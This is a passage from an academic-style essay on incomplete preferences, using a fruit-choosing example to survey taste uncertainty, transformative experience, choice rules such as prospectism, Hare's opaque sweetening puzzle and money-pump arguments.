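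Her willingness to pay shows that she expects to learn something, but not exactly what she expects to learn. Doubling the first function and halving its probability leaves the value of every menu unchanged, since ½ × 0.9 equals ¼ × 1.8. This is the common-scale problem again. Ahn and Sarver, in *Preference for flexibility and random choice*, solve it by also using what the person later picks. If Ana correctly anticipates her later choices and takes the durian from the larger menu half the time, the first function has probability one half.

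A lasting gap could have the opposite effect on a menu's value. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a prisoner at Auschwitz must choose which of her two children the guards will kill. *On the aversion to incomplete preferences* uses this example in a model where adding an unranked option makes a menu worse. In the "intrinsic" version, any gap on the menu lowers its value. In the "instrumental" version, a gap lowers it only if it affects the best options. If Ana preferred a ripe mango to everything else on offer, adding a durian and a salak she couldn't rank against each other would bother her only in the intrinsic version.

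We could therefore ask whether Ana would pay to add the salak to a menu with the durian or pay to leave it off. Paying to add it suggests that she expects to find out which she prefers, so any gap is tentative in Sen's sense, while paying to leave it off suggests that she expects to remain unable to rank them. Neither answer is conclusive, because someone with a total ordering may pay for a shorter menu to avoid the effort of thinking or the risk of regret, and someone with a gap may pay for a longer one because she hopes to close it.

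### Inferring taste uncertainty from experiments

Cooke (2017), in *Preference discovery and experimentation*, points out that Kreps-style models leave out how people learn their tastes, since the information arrives whatever they do. Cooke's agent learns by consuming things, so what she chooses now affects how much she gains from having a choice later.

His example is a commuter, Alice, who knows how much she likes the bus but has never tried Uber. She takes the bus to work on what she thinks is her last such commute, since her new job will be within walking distance. During the day she learns that the new job will start a few weeks late, and she takes an Uber home. Her opinion of both stayed the same all day, even though she seems to have reversed her preference. She switched because trying Uber became useful once she knew she would face the choice again.

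The value of consuming c today and choosing from menu A tomorrow is

W(c, A) = E[u(c)] + δ · E[max E[u(x) | u(c)]].

The first term is today's expected enjoyment. The second represents tomorrow's enjoyment, after Ana has learned how much she likes c, updated her estimate of each item x in A, and picked the item with the highest estimate. δ measures how much tomorrow matters relative to today.

Ana's first durian was worth trying only if she had enough later meals to benefit from it. In Cooke's model, whether she should try one also depends on what she can choose from tomorrow. If she can only have a pear tomorrow, she can't use what she would learn from eating a durian, so she should eat whatever she expects to enjoy most today. If she can choose between an apple and a durian tomorrow, she may try a durian today even though she expects to enjoy an apple more.

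She can also learn about one fruit by eating another. In Ana's two-function model, anyone who dislikes durian likes salak. If she eats a durian today, she has a reason to keep both an apple and a salak on tomorrow's menu, because she will then know which to take. If she eats an apple today, she will learn nothing, so she can safely commit now to the apple or the salak, whichever she expects to enjoy more.

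Cooke proves that such reversals partly identify a person's taste uncertainty, even if nobody observes her choosing menus. They can't identify it completely, but choices from a special class of small menus can. The result relies on one option being best and another worst under every possible utility function. These two options provide the common scale.

A person with a gap in her preferences might also take the bus one day and Uber the next. We can test whether she is experimenting by checking whether her choice depends on the options she will have tomorrow. If she is just as likely to try the durian when only a pear will be available tomorrow, she isn't experimenting, because learning whether she likes durian wouldn't help her choose. If she does experiment, she is probably unsure of her tastes, but she may have gaps too, since an agent with only a rough range of probabilities for liking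 something can still have a clear reason to try it.

### Noisy valuation

Another possibility is that Ana has a definite value for each fruit but can't read it accurately. Enke and Graeber (2023), in *Cognitive Uncertainty*, model someone who has a best answer to each question but gets only a noisy impression of it when she thinks. She doesn't fully trust this impression, so she combines it with a default, an intermediate answer that she would give without thinking:

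stated value = λ × impression + (1 − λ) × default.

The weight λ is smaller when the question is harder. If Ana's default for any fruit is £5 and λ is 0.5, a durian truly worth £9 to her gets a stated value of £7 on average, and a salak worth £3 gets £4. This shrinks the difference from £6 to £3. Because her impressions also vary between occasions, she will sometimes put the salak first.

Enke and Graeber ran online experiments with more than 3,000 people. After valuing a lottery, participants said how certain they were that their true valuation lay within a $1 window around their stated figure. They were less than fully certain in more than 80 per cent of these decisions. The less certain people were, the less their valuations responded to the probability of winning. The median among fully certain answers showed essentially no such insensitivity. Uncertain people also gave more variable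 answers when asked the same question again.

When the researchers wrote the probabilities as algebraic expressions or split the lotteries into several stages, participants became less certain and their answers moved closer to the middle. Nielsen and Rigotti also used algebraic expressions, and about half of their participants said they didn't know which gamble they preferred. The same difficulty can therefore look like noisy answers when people have to name a value, and like incomplete preferences when they can say they don't know.

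Enke and Graeber's certainty question can't distinguish a partial ordering from uncertainty about a total one, because participants report how certain they are about their "true valuation". Someone who is undecided at every price from £3 to £7 has no such figure, but she still has to enter a percentage. Enke and Graeber acknowledge that their measure may combine many difficulties, including uncertainty about one's preferences, poor memory and trouble with calculation. Their experiments also concerned lotteries, beliefs and forecasts, not goods that participants had never tried.

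An experimenter could instead ask Ana the same question many times, show her the average of her answers, and ask whether she accepts it as her ranking. If she has a definite value for each option but judges it with random error, she has a reason to accept, because averaging removes much of the error. If her preferences have a gap, the average only records how she happened to answer. Her agreement wouldn't prove that she had a complete ranking, but if she still felt undecided and adding a coin to one option made no difference, noise alone would be a poor explanation.

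### Paul's argument about transformative experience

All these models assume that Ana can describe her possible tastes in numbers before she has them. The philosopher L. A. Paul questioned this assumption in *Transformative Experience* (2014). One of Paul's examples is tasting durian for the first time. Crockett (2026) explains that this is an epistemic transformation, an experience that teaches something one couldn't have imagined beforehand. Hearing that people either love or despise durian doesn't tell Ana what it tastes like or how she will value it.

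Becoming a parent is Paul's main example of an experience that is also personally transformative, because it changes a person's core preferences. We can set out the argument in six steps:

1. To choose rationally, an agent must value each possible outcome and take the option with the highest expected value.
2. If she chooses on the basis of what her life would be like, the value of an outcome depends on what it is like to live through it.
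3. She can't know what a transformative experience is like before she has it.
4. So she can't value that outcome in advance.
5. The experience may also change her preferences, and standard theory doesn't tell her whether to use her earlier or her later ones.
6. So she can't rationally choose, on the basis of what it would be like, whether to have the experience.

*Breaking Up Rationally* locates both difficulties, the unknown value and the changing preferences, in the step where the agent assigns values to outcomes. Paul (2019), in *Reply to Symposiasts*, likewise describes a hole in the decision model where the value of the experience would normally go. A missing value is different from a missing ranking between two options whose values the agent knows, but it can leave options unranked, because the agent has nothing to compare with the other option's value.

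The claim about parenthood in Paul's *Transformative Choice* (2015) applies only if people decide on the basis of what they think being a parent would be like for them. Someone may have other reasons, such as wanting an heir. Pettigrew's *Transformative experience and decision theory* adds that the argument affects only theories in which utilities are real attitudes that can justify a choice. In other theories, utilities merely summarise preferences the agent already has, so the calculation isn't missing a value, but the agent may still lack a complete set of preferences to summarise.

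Some transformative options are also easy to rank. A person can prefer a quiet swim to a shark attack without ever having been bitten by a shark, just as Ana ranked a durian above a rotten apple without having tasted durian. *Transformative experiences, rational decisions and shark attacks* (2024) argues that the problem arises only when an experience could satisfy some of the agent's new core preferences and frustrate others.

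### Relying on other people's reports

The most direct reply is that we can know how good an experience is without knowing what it is like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes a thought experiment by Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa in which everyone who looks inside a box has a good experience, but nobody can describe it. It seems rational to look. If so, step 4 doesn't follow from step 3.

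Parenthood is harder because people's reports differ. Pettigrew handles this by treating the agent's possible utility functions as states of the world, like the faces of a coin. In his example, 70 per cent of a large random sample of people like the agent place a high value on being a parent, and 30 per cent a low one. If these values are 10 and 2, and staying childless is worth 6, becoming a parent has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6. Ana averaged her two utility functions in the same way.

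Paul objects that such a choice is inauthentic because the agent relies on other people's reactions instead of her own point of view. Pettigrew replies that she is using the survey to learn about herself. If she learned that the respondents' values were very different from hers in every other part of life, she would stop relying on them, while someone who simply deferred to the majority would have no reason to stop. This is a good answer to the charge that she is ignoring her own values. Authenticity is also an extra requirement, since a choice can have the highest expected value without being authentic in Paul's sense.

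The more serious difficulty is choosing which group of people to base the odds on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from the philosopher Sarah Moss. Suppose half of all people who experience childbirth call it miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who might decline one can't simply adopt the 50 per cent figure. With parenthood, she may not know which of her traits matter. If she can say only that her chance of loving it is between 10 and 50 per cent, she lacks the exact odds that a total ordering needs.

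Experience of similar things can make an agent less unsure of her tastes. Someone who has eaten red and green grapes has a fair idea of what a yellow one will taste like, and someone who helped bring up a much younger sibling knows something about being a parent. Paul replies that an experience isn't transformative for a person who already knows enough about it. This protects the argument from the objection, but it also means that parenthood may be transformative for fewer people than it first seems.

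Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, considers whether an AI system could supply the missing value by predicting what a person will like. Villiger argues that even a system that draws correct conclusions from all the available data can't make transformative choices rational, because the relevant data don't exist. There are no data about the person's own reaction, but there are data about other people, and a system that finds the people who most resemble her is doing a more detailed version of Pettigrew's survey. If the survey can justify a probability, a good prediction should be able to as well, unless there is no fact yet about what she will come to value or her group is too unusual for the data to be informative.

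The agent could instead decide on the basis of what she does know, such as the effects on her income or health. Paul argues that the unknown value of the experience could outweigh these effects. *Rational transformative decision-making* proposes that an agent who desires the outcome control this risk by using what she knows from earlier decisions of the same kind. Someone who has gladly emigrated twice and never regretted it has some evidence about a third move, but someone facing her first big decision has no such record.

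### Averaging over one's selves

Surveys don't solve the problem of changing preferences. Someone may know exactly how she will feel as a parent and still not know whether to follow her present values or her future ones. Pettigrew proposes a weighted sum. If uₜ is the agent's utility function at time t, and βₜ is the weight she gives to that time, the value of an outcome is

Σ βₜ · uₜ(outcome).

Suppose a woman now values life as a parent at 3 and life without children at 6. If she adopts a child, she will come to care more about family and less about seeing friends, and will value life as a parent at 9. If she doesn't adopt, her values will stay the same. If she gives weight β to her present values and 1 − β to her future values, adopting is worth 3β + 9(1 − β) = 9 − 6β, and not adopting is worth 6. She should adopt if β is less than one half.

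The formula gives her a total ordering once she has a weight, but it doesn't determine the weight. Pettigrew considers giving more weight to selves whose values are closer to one's present ones. This would let a left-wing voter largely ignore the right-wing views she may hold in old age. It would also let a childless person dismiss the values of the parent she might become merely because they differ from her own, which Pettigrew thinks is a mistake. Her views about which values are worth having don't determine the weight either, because parenthood may change those views too.

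If several weights are reasonable, the gap can return. Adopting is worth 7.2 at β = 0.3, which is better than not adopting, but only 4.8 at β = 0.7, which is worse. An agent who could defend either weight would have to pick one arbitrarily to get a total ordering. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) raises the further problem that plans can become inconsistent if people reassess the weights at each decision. The woman starts the adoption process in spring with a weight of 0.4 and abandons it in autumn with a weight of 0.6, although she has learned nothing new about children or herself.

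The sum also needs a common scale for the different selves. Randell (2023), in *The Value of Risk in Transformative Experience*, examines Pettigrew's use of gambles to measure utility. In such a gamble, the best outcome might be worth 10 and the worst 0. If a person finds a 75 per cent chance of the best and a 25 per cent chance of the worst as good as a third outcome for certain, that third outcome is worth 7.5. Randell objects that risk can be part of what makes an experience valuable. A mountaineer may not want a guaranteed summit, because reaching it would no longer be the same achievement. A gamble over guaranteed outcomes would then fail to measure the value of the risky climb.

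Another limitation is that the method requires the person to name one gamble exactly as good as the outcome. Someone who can't rank the outcome against any chance between 60 and 80 per cent has no such gamble, so the method can't first establish that her preferences are complete.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul's more basic objection to averaging is that it treats future selves like other people whose interests we have to balance. Some people do see their future selves that way. In an example from Derek Parfit, a young Russian socialist who will inherit a fortune tells his wife that, if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. He wouldn't count a contented landowner's pleasure as a benefit to himself. Most prospective parents don't expect to become different people, so the objection is weaker for them, but they still need a reason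 for the weights they choose.

### Choosing in order to find out

Paul herself suggests that people can choose a transformative experience because they want to discover what it is like. This avoids step 4, since a person can know that she wants to find out without knowing what she will find. The suggestion works well for durian, because Ana may be trying it mostly out of curiosity, and if she dislikes it she loses little and can go back to apples.

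Cooke's model works less well for parenthood. In the model, trying something provides useful information because the agent can choose differently tomorrow. A parent who discovers that she dislikes being one can't return to her previous life, so the discovery has little value of that kind. She would have to want it for its own sake, enough to outweigh years of a life she might not enjoy. To judge that, she needs at least a rough idea of how good or bad those years could be, which Paul says she lacks. Remaining childless would also teach her what that life is like, so curiosity alone doesn't favour having a child.

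### Thinking before choosing

A recent proposal is to refine one's values before acting on them. London and Mohseni study an agent who pauses to distinguish versions of an option she had been treating as one. They prove that, under broad conditions, she can expect to gain from doing so. They assume that her current value for an option equals the value she expects it to have after reflection, and that reflection might reveal a difference between its versions.

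Suppose someone values adopting at 5 and not adopting at 6. She could adopt an infant or an older child, but she hasn't considered which she would prefer. She thinks reflection would show that one is worth 8 to her and the other 2, but she doesn't know which. The average is 5, so she doesn't expect reflection to make adoption in general look better. But after reflecting she could choose the version worth 8, which is 2 better than not adopting. Reflecting first is therefore worthwhile if the effort sets her back by less than 2.

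This advice is useful for people whose options are vague, and London and Mohseni show that it can resolve some apparent conflicts between values. But they distinguish it from transformative experience, because their agent only clarifies commitments she already has. Ana can learn by reflection that she cares more about texture than smell, but not what durian tastes like. Some conflicts may also remain because the agent thinks it would be wrong to trade one value against another, as some followers of Kant think it is wrong to put a price on a person.

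### Leaving the options unranked

The remaining reply accepts that the agent may have no ranking. On this view, someone deciding whether to become a parent can know a good deal about both lives and still neither prefer one nor regard them as tied. This fits the likely result of a sweetening test, which is that a £100 tax credit for new parents would leave her undecided. A defender of averaging can say she has a hidden preference worth more than £100. That becomes less convincing if she is equally undecided when the £100 goes to people without children, because a large enough sum would reveal a fixed preference for either life in at least one of the two cases.

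Treating the options as unranked also requires less information than the other replies do. The agent doesn't need exact odds, fixed weights for her future selves or a scale that covers all of them. She can use whatever comparisons she has, for instance by ruling out adopting when she couldn't look after the child.

Villiger warns against treating what he calls hard choices and transformative choices alike. In a hard choice, the options are on a par, meaning that the agent can compare them but finds neither better and doesn't regard them as equal. She can then give herself a new reason to choose one by committing herself to it. In a transformative choice, she can't assess the options' expected values. The patient weighing years of life against quality of life is close to facing a hard choice, and Ana before her first durian is close to facing a transformative one. A prospective parent may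 face both, since she doesn't know what she would gain and, even if she did, might be unable to weigh it against what she would lose.

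## How should an agent choose between options it has not ranked?

Suppose Ana has to take one fruit from a bowl that holds an apple, a durian and a salak, and she can't rank any of them against the others. None of the fruits is best, because a best option must be at least as good as every other option. Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, pointed out that people may have to choose before they have finished judging the options. They can still take a maximal option, meaning that they prefer no other option to it. All three fruits are maximal for Ana.

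### Maximal and best options

A finite menu always has a maximal option if the agent's preferences don't run in a circle. She can start with any option and keep swapping it for one she prefers. Without circles, she never gets back an option she has given up, so the swaps must eventually stop at a maximal option.

Every best option is also maximal. Sen explained that the reverse is always true in a total ordering, and is true in a partial ordering whenever the menu has a best option. Suppose the red apple is best on some menu and the green apple is maximal. The red apple is at least as good as the green one, but Ana doesn't prefer it, since the green one is maximal. The green apple must therefore be at least as good as the red. By transitivity, it is at least as good as everything on the menu, so it is also best.

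Sen used the distinction to reinterpret the story of Buridan's ass, which starved between two haystacks because it couldn't decide which to eat. On the usual reading, the ass was indifferent, so both haystacks were best and it could have eaten either. Sen found it more interesting to suppose that the ass couldn't rank them. Then neither was best, and an ass that insisted on a best option would starve. But both haystacks were maximal, while starving wasn't, because the ass preferred either haystack to starving. It should have eaten one, even without a reason to choose it over the other.

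### Rules that go further

Ana may want more guidance than "take anything maximal". Suppose again that her ranking comes from two utility functions. The first gives the apple 0.40, the durian 0.90 and the salak 0.30, and the second gives them 0.40, 0.20 and 0.80. With these utilities, the main rules lead to different choices.

| Rule | What Ana may take |
|---|---|
| Take any maximal option | Apple, durian or salak |
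| Take an option that is best under some utility function | Durian or salak |
| Keep what you have unless you prefer something else | Apple, if she already holds it |
| Put off the choice unless a maximal option beats something on the menu | Nothing yet |
| Try something in order to learn | Durian or salak, if she has another meal to come |

A drawback of taking any maximal option is that Ana may take the apple even though she prefers an even chance of the durian or the salak. If she is willing to toss a coin to choose between those two, that chance is effectively one of her options, and the apple is no longer maximal.

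The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a stricter rule, under which an option is admissible only if it is best according to at least one of the agent's utility functions. The durian is best under the first function and the salak under the second. The apple is best under neither, so Ana may not take it, even though she doesn't prefer either of the other fruits to it.

Levi also included weighted averages of the functions. The apple is still not best under any of them, because either the durian or the salak is worth at least 0.55 under every average. A pear worth 0.60 under both functions would not be best under either one, but it would be best under the average that gives each half the weight. Adding averages to the set changes none of Ana's comparisons, but it can change which options Levi's rule allows.

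The drawback of Levi's rule is that a choice between two options can depend on what else is available. Ana may take the apple when the only alternative is the durian, because the second function ranks the apple higher. She may also take it when the only alternative is the salak, because the first function ranks the apple higher. When all three are available, she is not permitted to take it. This violates a consistency condition that Gerasimou (2012) calls Expansion in *Asymmetric Dominance, Deferral and Status Quo Bias in a Theory of Choice*. Expansion requires that an option choosable from each of several menus also be choosable from the menu that combines them. The rule that permits any maximal option satisfies this condition. Levi could reply that only the larger menu has something better than the apple for each of Ana's possible palates.

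Ana might still want the apple because it is safe. Its lowest value under the two functions is 0.40, compared with 0.30 for the salak and 0.20 for the durian. But comparing lowest values only makes sense if the two functions share a scale, because multiplying the second one by ten would make the durian the "safe" choice.

### Counting possible rankings

*Take the sugar* (Hare 2010) develops prospectism, a rule similar to Levi's. An agent's coherent completions are the ways of filling all the gaps in her ranking while keeping every preference she already has. An action is permissible if it has the highest expected utility under at least one coherent completion.

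Suppose Ana can choose a durian, a durian with a coin, or a salak. Every completion of her preferences ranks the durian with the coin above the durian alone, so she must not take the durian alone. She may take either of the other options, because some completions rank the durian with the coin first and others rank the salak first.

*Ensemble prospectism* (Kaivanto, 2017) proposes a rule that singles out one option, partly to answer the objection in *Prospectism and the weak money pump argument* (Peterson, 2015) that a series of permissible choices can lose money. The rule treats the completions as voters. Leaving aside ties, this menu has three completions, with the salak first, second or last. The sweetened durian ranks first in two of them, so the rule selects it.

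The result depends on how many inferior options are available. Suppose the bowl also holds two damaged salaks, one worse than the other, and Ana can't rank either against the durians. There are now ten possible rankings, and the good salak comes first in six of them. Adding two fruits that she would never take has changed the winner, although neither affects how salak compares with durian. Counting also gives every ranking equal weight merely because Ana has no reason to weight them differently, which is the same mistake the symmetry argument makes.

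### Keeping, waiting and trying

Under Bewley's rule, Ana keeps what she has unless she prefers something else. If she is holding the apple when the host offers her the bowl, she keeps it, and she would do the same with the durian. This makes her choices predictable and can stop her from swapping back and forth at a loss. But it gives a host who hands out the first fruit a lot of influence over what she eats, and it gives her no guidance if she arrives without a fruit.

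The rule can have odd results when risky options are available. If Ana has an apple, she will swap it for the even ticket, which she prefers. Half the time she gets the salak from the ticket and keeps it, even though she would have refused to swap her apple directly for the salak.

Keeping the status quo differs from putting off a choice. Gerasimou gives the example of a consumer facing two insurance policies. If she owns neither and can't decide, she defers and stays uninsured. If she already owns one and keeps it after comparing it with the other, the status quo is one of the two policies she compared.

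Gerasimou proposes a rule for deferral. The agent takes an option only if she prefers no other option on the menu to it and prefers it to at least one other. If no option passes both tests, she chooses nothing. Ana therefore takes nothing from a bowl with a durian and a salak, which she has not ranked. If the host adds a durian with a coin, she takes it, because she prefers it to the plain durian and prefers neither of the other options to it. The salak is still maximal, but she doesn't prefer it to either durian, so it fails the second test.

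This reproduces the attraction effect, which marketing researchers reported in 1982. People choose an option more often when the menu also includes a clearly inferior version of it. The rule therefore plausibly describes how people behave but is a poor guide for Ana, because a stallholder could get her to buy the sweetened durian over the salak just by displaying a plain durian next to it.

What an agent loses by waiting also depends on what happens meanwhile. Participants in the headset experiment could defer for 50p, but Buridan's ass would starve if it deferred for too long. Gerasimou does not include "choose nothing" among the options, because someone who defers may not have compared deferring with choosing one of them. If the ass does make that comparison, it prefers each haystack to starvation, so both haystacks pass both tests and it eats one.

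If the gap in Ana's ranking is tentative, she can do better by tasting an unfamiliar fruit than by waiting. Suppose she has two meals left, one of her two utility functions will turn out to describe her actual preferences, and the first bite of either unfamiliar fruit will show her which. Her total enjoyment from each plan is as follows.

| Plan for two meals | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
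| Apple both times | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Durian, then whichever fruit is best | 1.80 | 1.00 |
| Salak, then whichever fruit is best | 1.20 | 1.60 |

Both plans for trying something new beat eating two apples, whichever utility function she has. But she can't rank the two plans, so she still has to pick which fruit to try first. If she might dislike both fruits, trying one is no longer sure to beat eating two apples, because a durian she dislikes followed by an apple gives her only 0.60.

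### Two closed boxes

These rules assume that Ana knows which fruit she is choosing. In Hare's opaque sweetening puzzle, she doesn't. A fair coin toss decides which of two closed boxes holds the durian and which holds the salak. Ana doesn't see the result. The host then puts a coin in the left box while she watches, and she may take one box.

| Ana takes | If the durian is on the left | If the durian is on the right |
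|---|---|---|
| Left box | Durian with coin | Salak with coin |
| Right box | Salak | Durian |

The coin is too small to make Ana prefer one fruit to the other. So if she could see inside the boxes, she would have no preference between them, however the toss had landed.

Under prospectism, she must take the left box. A coin worth 0.05 gives the boxes these expected values:

| Utility function | Left box | Right box |
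|---|---|---|
| First | ½ × 0.95 + ½ × 0.35 = 0.65 | ½ × 0.30 + ½ × 0.90 = 0.60 |
| Second | ½ × 0.25 + ½ × 0.85 = 0.55 | ½ × 0.80 + ½ × 0.20 = 0.50 |

The left box has the higher expected value under every completion of her preferences. Each box has an even chance of holding each fruit, so the fruits add the same amount to both expected values, and only the coin makes them differ.

Levi's rule also leads Ana to take the left box. If she ranks lotteries by agreement between her utility functions, she strictly prefers the left box, so a rule that lets her take any maximal option leads to the same choice. Anyone who thinks she is permitted to take the right box has to reject that way of ranking lotteries or deny that she must act on it.

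Schoenfield (2014), in *Decision Making in the Face of Parity*, rejects the rule that an agent must choose an option if every value function gives it a higher expected value. She relies instead on a principle called LINK. Under LINK, an agent who is certain that one of two options will turn out better must choose it, and an agent who is certain that neither will turn out better may choose either. In Schoenfield's example, a donor is choosing between a meals programme for homeless people and an arts programme at a school, which are on a par. One is to the east and the other to the west, but the donor has forgotten which is which. By driving east, the donor could also give a lift to a traveller with a heavy suitcase. Every value function therefore gives driving east a higher expected value, but the donor knows that it won't turn out better than driving west, so LINK permits either direction.

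Bales and colleagues reach the same conclusion through a principle they call Competitiveness. An action is competitive if, in every possible state of the world, its result is no worse than that of any alternative. They hold that choosing a competitive action is always permissible. Whichever way the toss lands, Ana prefers neither box to the other, so both boxes are competitive.

### Why take the left box?

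Hare offers two arguments for the left box. The simpler one is that the coin gives Ana a reason to take the left box, and she knows of no reason to take the right one. Any reason for the right box, such as the chance of a durian, is equally a reason for the left.

Bales and colleagues reply that we can't always add up the parts of an option in this way. They imagine someone whose house has burned down. A charity tosses a coin to decide which of two boxes gets a voucher for a suit shop and which gets a voucher for a casual clothes shop. It adds a dollar to the right-hand box, and if the coin lands heads, it also adds a suit to each box.

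| Box | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Suit voucher, suit and dollar | Casual voucher and dollar |
| Left | Casual voucher and suit | Suit voucher |

The person usually can't rank the vouchers, but much prefers the casual voucher together with a suit to anything that includes the suit voucher. They should take the left box, which has an even chance of containing that combination. But if we consider the parts separately, both boxes have the same chances of each voucher and of a suit, and only the right box has the dollar.

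The example undermines Hare's argument more than his conclusion. Counting parts gives the wrong answer here because the suit is worth more alongside the casual voucher, whereas Ana's coin is worth the same with either fruit. Prospectism evaluates whole outcomes rather than their parts, so it also recommends the left box in the charity example, provided the preference for the combination is strong enough under every completion.

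Hare's other argument compares the puzzle with a simpler one. Suppose there is only one closed box, which holds either the durian or the salak with equal probability. Ana can take the box alone or take it with a coin. She should obviously take the coin. As in the two-box case, she is choosing between even odds of the two fruits with a coin and the same odds without one. If only the possible prizes and their probabilities matter, she must take the coin in both cases.

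Bales and colleagues deny that only these matter. Taking the coin gives Ana a result she prefers whichever fruit is inside when there is one box, but never when there are two. They also point out that the comparison no longer holds when the odds change. Suppose the host rolls a die and puts the durian in the left box only on a six. The left box with its coin is then worth 0.45 and the right box 0.80 under the first function, and 0.75 and 0.30 under the second. Prospectism now permits either box, although with one box she should still take the coin whatever the odds.

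According to Bales and colleagues, prospectism requires choosing the sweetened box only when the odds are exactly even. This is true if we allow completions that put the two fruits any distance apart. With Ana's two functions, she must take the left box whenever its chance of holding the durian is between about 46 and 54 per cent. Outside that range, the likely difference in fruit matters more than the coin.

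The permissive view has a problem when more coins are added. Ana's gap is too wide for eleven coins to close, so Competitiveness would still allow her to take the right box if the left one had eleven coins in it, even though the left box would be worth 0.55 more under both functions.

Repetition also favours the left box. Suppose Ana faces 1,000 pairs of boxes, each with its own toss, and her enjoyment adds up. Always taking the left box gives her roughly the same mixture of fruit as always taking the right, plus 1,000 coins. Her total has about a 99 per cent chance of being higher under both functions. With 100 pairs, the chance is about 63 per cent. In a single round it is zero, so this argument won't persuade someone who faces the boxes only once.

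### Why allow either box?

Schoenfield's best argument is that we use expected value because we often don't know which option will turn out better. If Ana knows that neither box will turn out better than the other, calculating expected values can't help her get something better. Schoenfield compares this to a doctor who recommends spinach over kale for your health, even though you both know that neither would make you healthier than the other.

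Hare himself found this argument forceful. Ana already knows that if she could look inside, she would think it permissible to take the right box. It seems strange that she could be obliged not to take it only because she lacks information that would certainly remove the obligation.

Many people still feel that the donor should help the traveller. Schoenfield suggests that driving west may show bad character even if it is permissible. The feeling may also carry over from ordinary choices. In those choices, we can rarely rule out that the options are equally good or that one is better, so the sweetened option is the sensible choice.

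The permissive view is harder to defend if it also requires agents to choose certain options. Bales and colleagues consider a stronger principle, under which an agent must take a competitive option when only some options are competitive. Three bets on a fair three-way draw illustrate the difficulty.

| Bet | First result | Second result | Third result |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Durian with coin | Salak | Durian |
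| Y | Durian | Durian with coin | Salak |
| Z | Salak | Durian | Durian with coin |

When Ana is offered X and Y, she prefers X's prize on the first result and has no preference between the bets' prizes on either of the other two. Only X is competitive, so she must take it. By the same reasoning, she must take Y over Z, and Z over X. These requirements form a cycle, although all three bets offer the same prizes with the same probabilities. In *Parity and Pareto*, Hedden identifies a similar problem for principles about benefits to different people that use "not worse" where they should use "at least as good". He argues that this problem undermines some arguments about choice under uncertainty. The weaker Competitiveness principle avoids the cycle because it permits options but never requires them.

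At least one of three plausible claims about the boxes must therefore be false: that Ana must take the coin when there is one box, that options with the same prizes and probabilities call for the same choice, and that any competitive option is permissible. *Hard Choices Made Harder* also bases an impossibility result on opaque sweetening. A narrower principle, Negative Dominance, doesn't settle the matter, because it applies only when no possible prize from one option beats any possible prize from the other. Here, a durian with a coin beats a plain durian.

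Wlodek Rabinowicz, who discusses unranked outcomes and risk together in *Incommensurability Meets Risk* (2021), has an account of value that helps explain the disagreement. On this account, one thing is better than another if everyone ought to prefer it, and two things are on a par if it is permissible to prefer either. It is permissible to prefer the durian with the coin to the salak, or the reverse. But if all permissible sets of preferences follow expected utility theory, they all rank the left box above the right one. The left box can therefore be better even though its contents are certain not to be better than the right box's. A supporter of LINK would answer that the account, combined with expected utility theory, gives the wrong result here.

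### Boxes of untried fruit

LINK applies only if the agent is certain that neither option will turn out better. Schoenfield's donor meets this condition because the donor knows the two programmes are on a par. Ana may not meet it, because she has never tasted the fruit.

Suppose one of the two utility functions will turn out to be hers. The choice will then certainly matter, because one box will turn out better than the other, but she doesn't know which. Whichever function is hers, there is an even chance that the left box will be 0.65 better for her than the right and an even chance that it will be 0.55 worse, so she gains a coin on average by taking the left box. Schoenfield accepts that someone with this kind of uncertainty should take the sweetened option.

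Schoenfield also allows a version of LINK based on preferences instead of value. On that version, Ana's gap might be enough to permit either box, since she currently prefers neither fruit. But if she is choosing for enjoyment, how the fruit will taste to her matters more than her current lack of a preference. The left box is therefore the better choice when her gap comes only from inexperience. The right box is easier to defend if she has tasted both fruits many times and still can't weigh richness against sharpness.

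## Can an agent with a partial ordering be led into a sure loss?

The rule that Ana may take any maximal option applies to one choice at a time. If she follows it through a series of choices, she can end up with something worse than she had at the start. Suppose she owns a durian, and a stallholder tells her in advance about two offers:

1. She can swap the durian for a salak.
2. If she does, she can then hand back the salak and pay a coin to recover the durian.

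She can't rank the two fruits, so she may accept the first offer. The coin is worth too little to let her rank the options in the second offer, so she may accept that too. If she accepts both, she ends up with her original durian and one coin less. Philosophers and economists call a series of trades like this a money pump.

A coin is worth 0.05, so her two utility functions value a durian minus a coin at 0.85 and 0.15. They value the salak at 0.30 and 0.80. If she had been indifferent between the fruits, she would have refused to pay the coin and avoided the loss.

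Her preferences permit this loss but don't require it. She can refuse either offer without passing up anything she prefers, and if she accepted each one with a 50% chance, she would lose money one time in four. Circular preferences, by contrast, would lead her into a loss. If she preferred salak to durian, apple to salak and durian to apple, and would pay a coin for each swap, she would pay three coins to get back to the fruit she started with.

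### From a permitted loss to a required one

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) concedes that the two offers make a poor scheme for the stallholder, who may end up merely trading a salak for a durian. But he uses the same offers to build a scheme in which Ana has to lose.

The argument assumes that it is irrational to pay knowingly for something you could have kept for free. Accepting both offers must therefore be a mistake, but it isn't obvious which acceptance is the mistaken one. By the time Ana pays the coin, she can no longer keep the durian for free, and she doesn't prefer the salak to what she gets for the coin. Gustafsson holds that the rationality of a choice depends only on what the agent can still reach from it, a principle called decision-tree separability. If so, paying the coin isn't irrational, and the mistake was giving up the durian.

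Gustafsson adds that whether this was a mistake can't depend on what Ana does next, so she should refuse to give up the durian even if she would have kept the salak. As a general precaution, an agent shouldn't pass up an option if doing so might leave her with a worse version of it and can't get her anything she prefers to it.

Precaution protects Ana from the two offers but exposes her to a longer series. The stallholder now makes up to four offers and stops as soon as Ana accepts one. If she refuses them all, she keeps her durian for free.

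| Offer | If she accepts | What she may end up with if she refuses | Under precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Durian less one coin | Durian less two coins, or salak | She must accept |
| 2 | Durian less two coins | Salak | She may do either |
| 3 | Salak | Durian, or salak less a coin | She must accept |
| 4 | Salak less a coin | Durian | She may do either |

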